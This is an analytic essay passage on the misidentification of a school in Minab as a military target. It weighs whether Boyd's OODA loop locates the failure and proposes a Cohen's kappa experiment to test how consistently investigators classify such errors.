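A rise in total harm is also compatible with better identification. Suppose a force carries out 20 strikes in one year, four of which kill civilians, and 50 the next, eight of which do. The number of strikes that kill civilians has doubled, but their share has fallen from 20 to 16 per cent. Judging the software requires knowing that share. The Airwars finding is best read as evidence against confident claims that Maven protected civilians, but it doesn't establish that Maven caused the additional deaths.

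### Which stage failed at Minab?

Two careful investigators could read the same reports about the school and fill in this table differently.

| Reported failure | One investigator's answer | Another's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The database had the school as a military site | Observation: staff received old information | Orientation: staff saw the site through an old belief |
| The 2019 note never reached the database | Observation: the news did not arrive | Orientation: the organisation did not revise its picture |
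| Staff revalidated the target several times | Orientation: they expected a base and saw one | Observation: they did not look at recent evidence |
| Commanders bypassed the warnings | Decision: they chose to go ahead | Orientation: they had come to regard the warnings as routine |
| Central Command restricted the lessons of the interviews | Feedback from action to observation | The same |

The investigators agree only in the last row. The public evidence does not show what the reviewers looked at or what the commanders thought the warnings meant, so the other disagreements do not come from careless reading. The full inquiry might resolve those in the third and fourth rows. It would help less with the first two, where the investigators accept the same facts and differ only over which stage of the loop a database belongs to.

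Some of the most useful causes do not fit in the table's right-hand columns: a tool had no link to a database, responsibility for an entry was unclear, at least to outsiders, and headquarters wanted more targets than analysts could check. A diagram of who maintains each record and who passes it to whom would show these causes, whereas the loop describes what somebody does with a record once it arrives.

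A defender of Boyd could answer that an army's records are its memory, so an outdated database is literally a faulty orientation. This argument has some merit. The repeated revalidation of a school as a naval base is almost a textbook example of the problem Boyd described in "Destruction and Creation". His account explains why several reviews might all fail much better than the four-step loop does, because the loop starts every cycle with a fresh observation and so suggests that each review was a new chance to discover the truth.

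But this defence makes orientation very broad. It includes a sailor's fear of another *Stark*, a Patriot's classification criteria, an officer's misunderstanding of a switch and an entry in a database from the 1980s. Because an investigator can correctly attribute nearly any misidentification to orientation, doing so is not much help.

An experimenter could measure how serious the problem is. She would give pairs of trained investigators the same 30 accident reports and ask them to name the stage at which each error began. The usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, allows for lucky matches:

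κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If investigators use the four stages equally often, they will agree by chance in 25 per cent of cases. If they actually agree in 55 per cent, kappa is 0.30/0.75, or 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement. A second group could sort the same reports under plainer headings, such as "outdated record", "misleading display", "missing communication" and "wrong rule for firing". If the second group's kappa were clearly higher, investigators would have a reason to prefer those headings.

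She should also ask both groups what they would fix. Investigators might all label Minab "orientation" and still disagree about whether to retrain the analysts, connect the 2019 tool to the database or stop commanders from dismissing the alerts.
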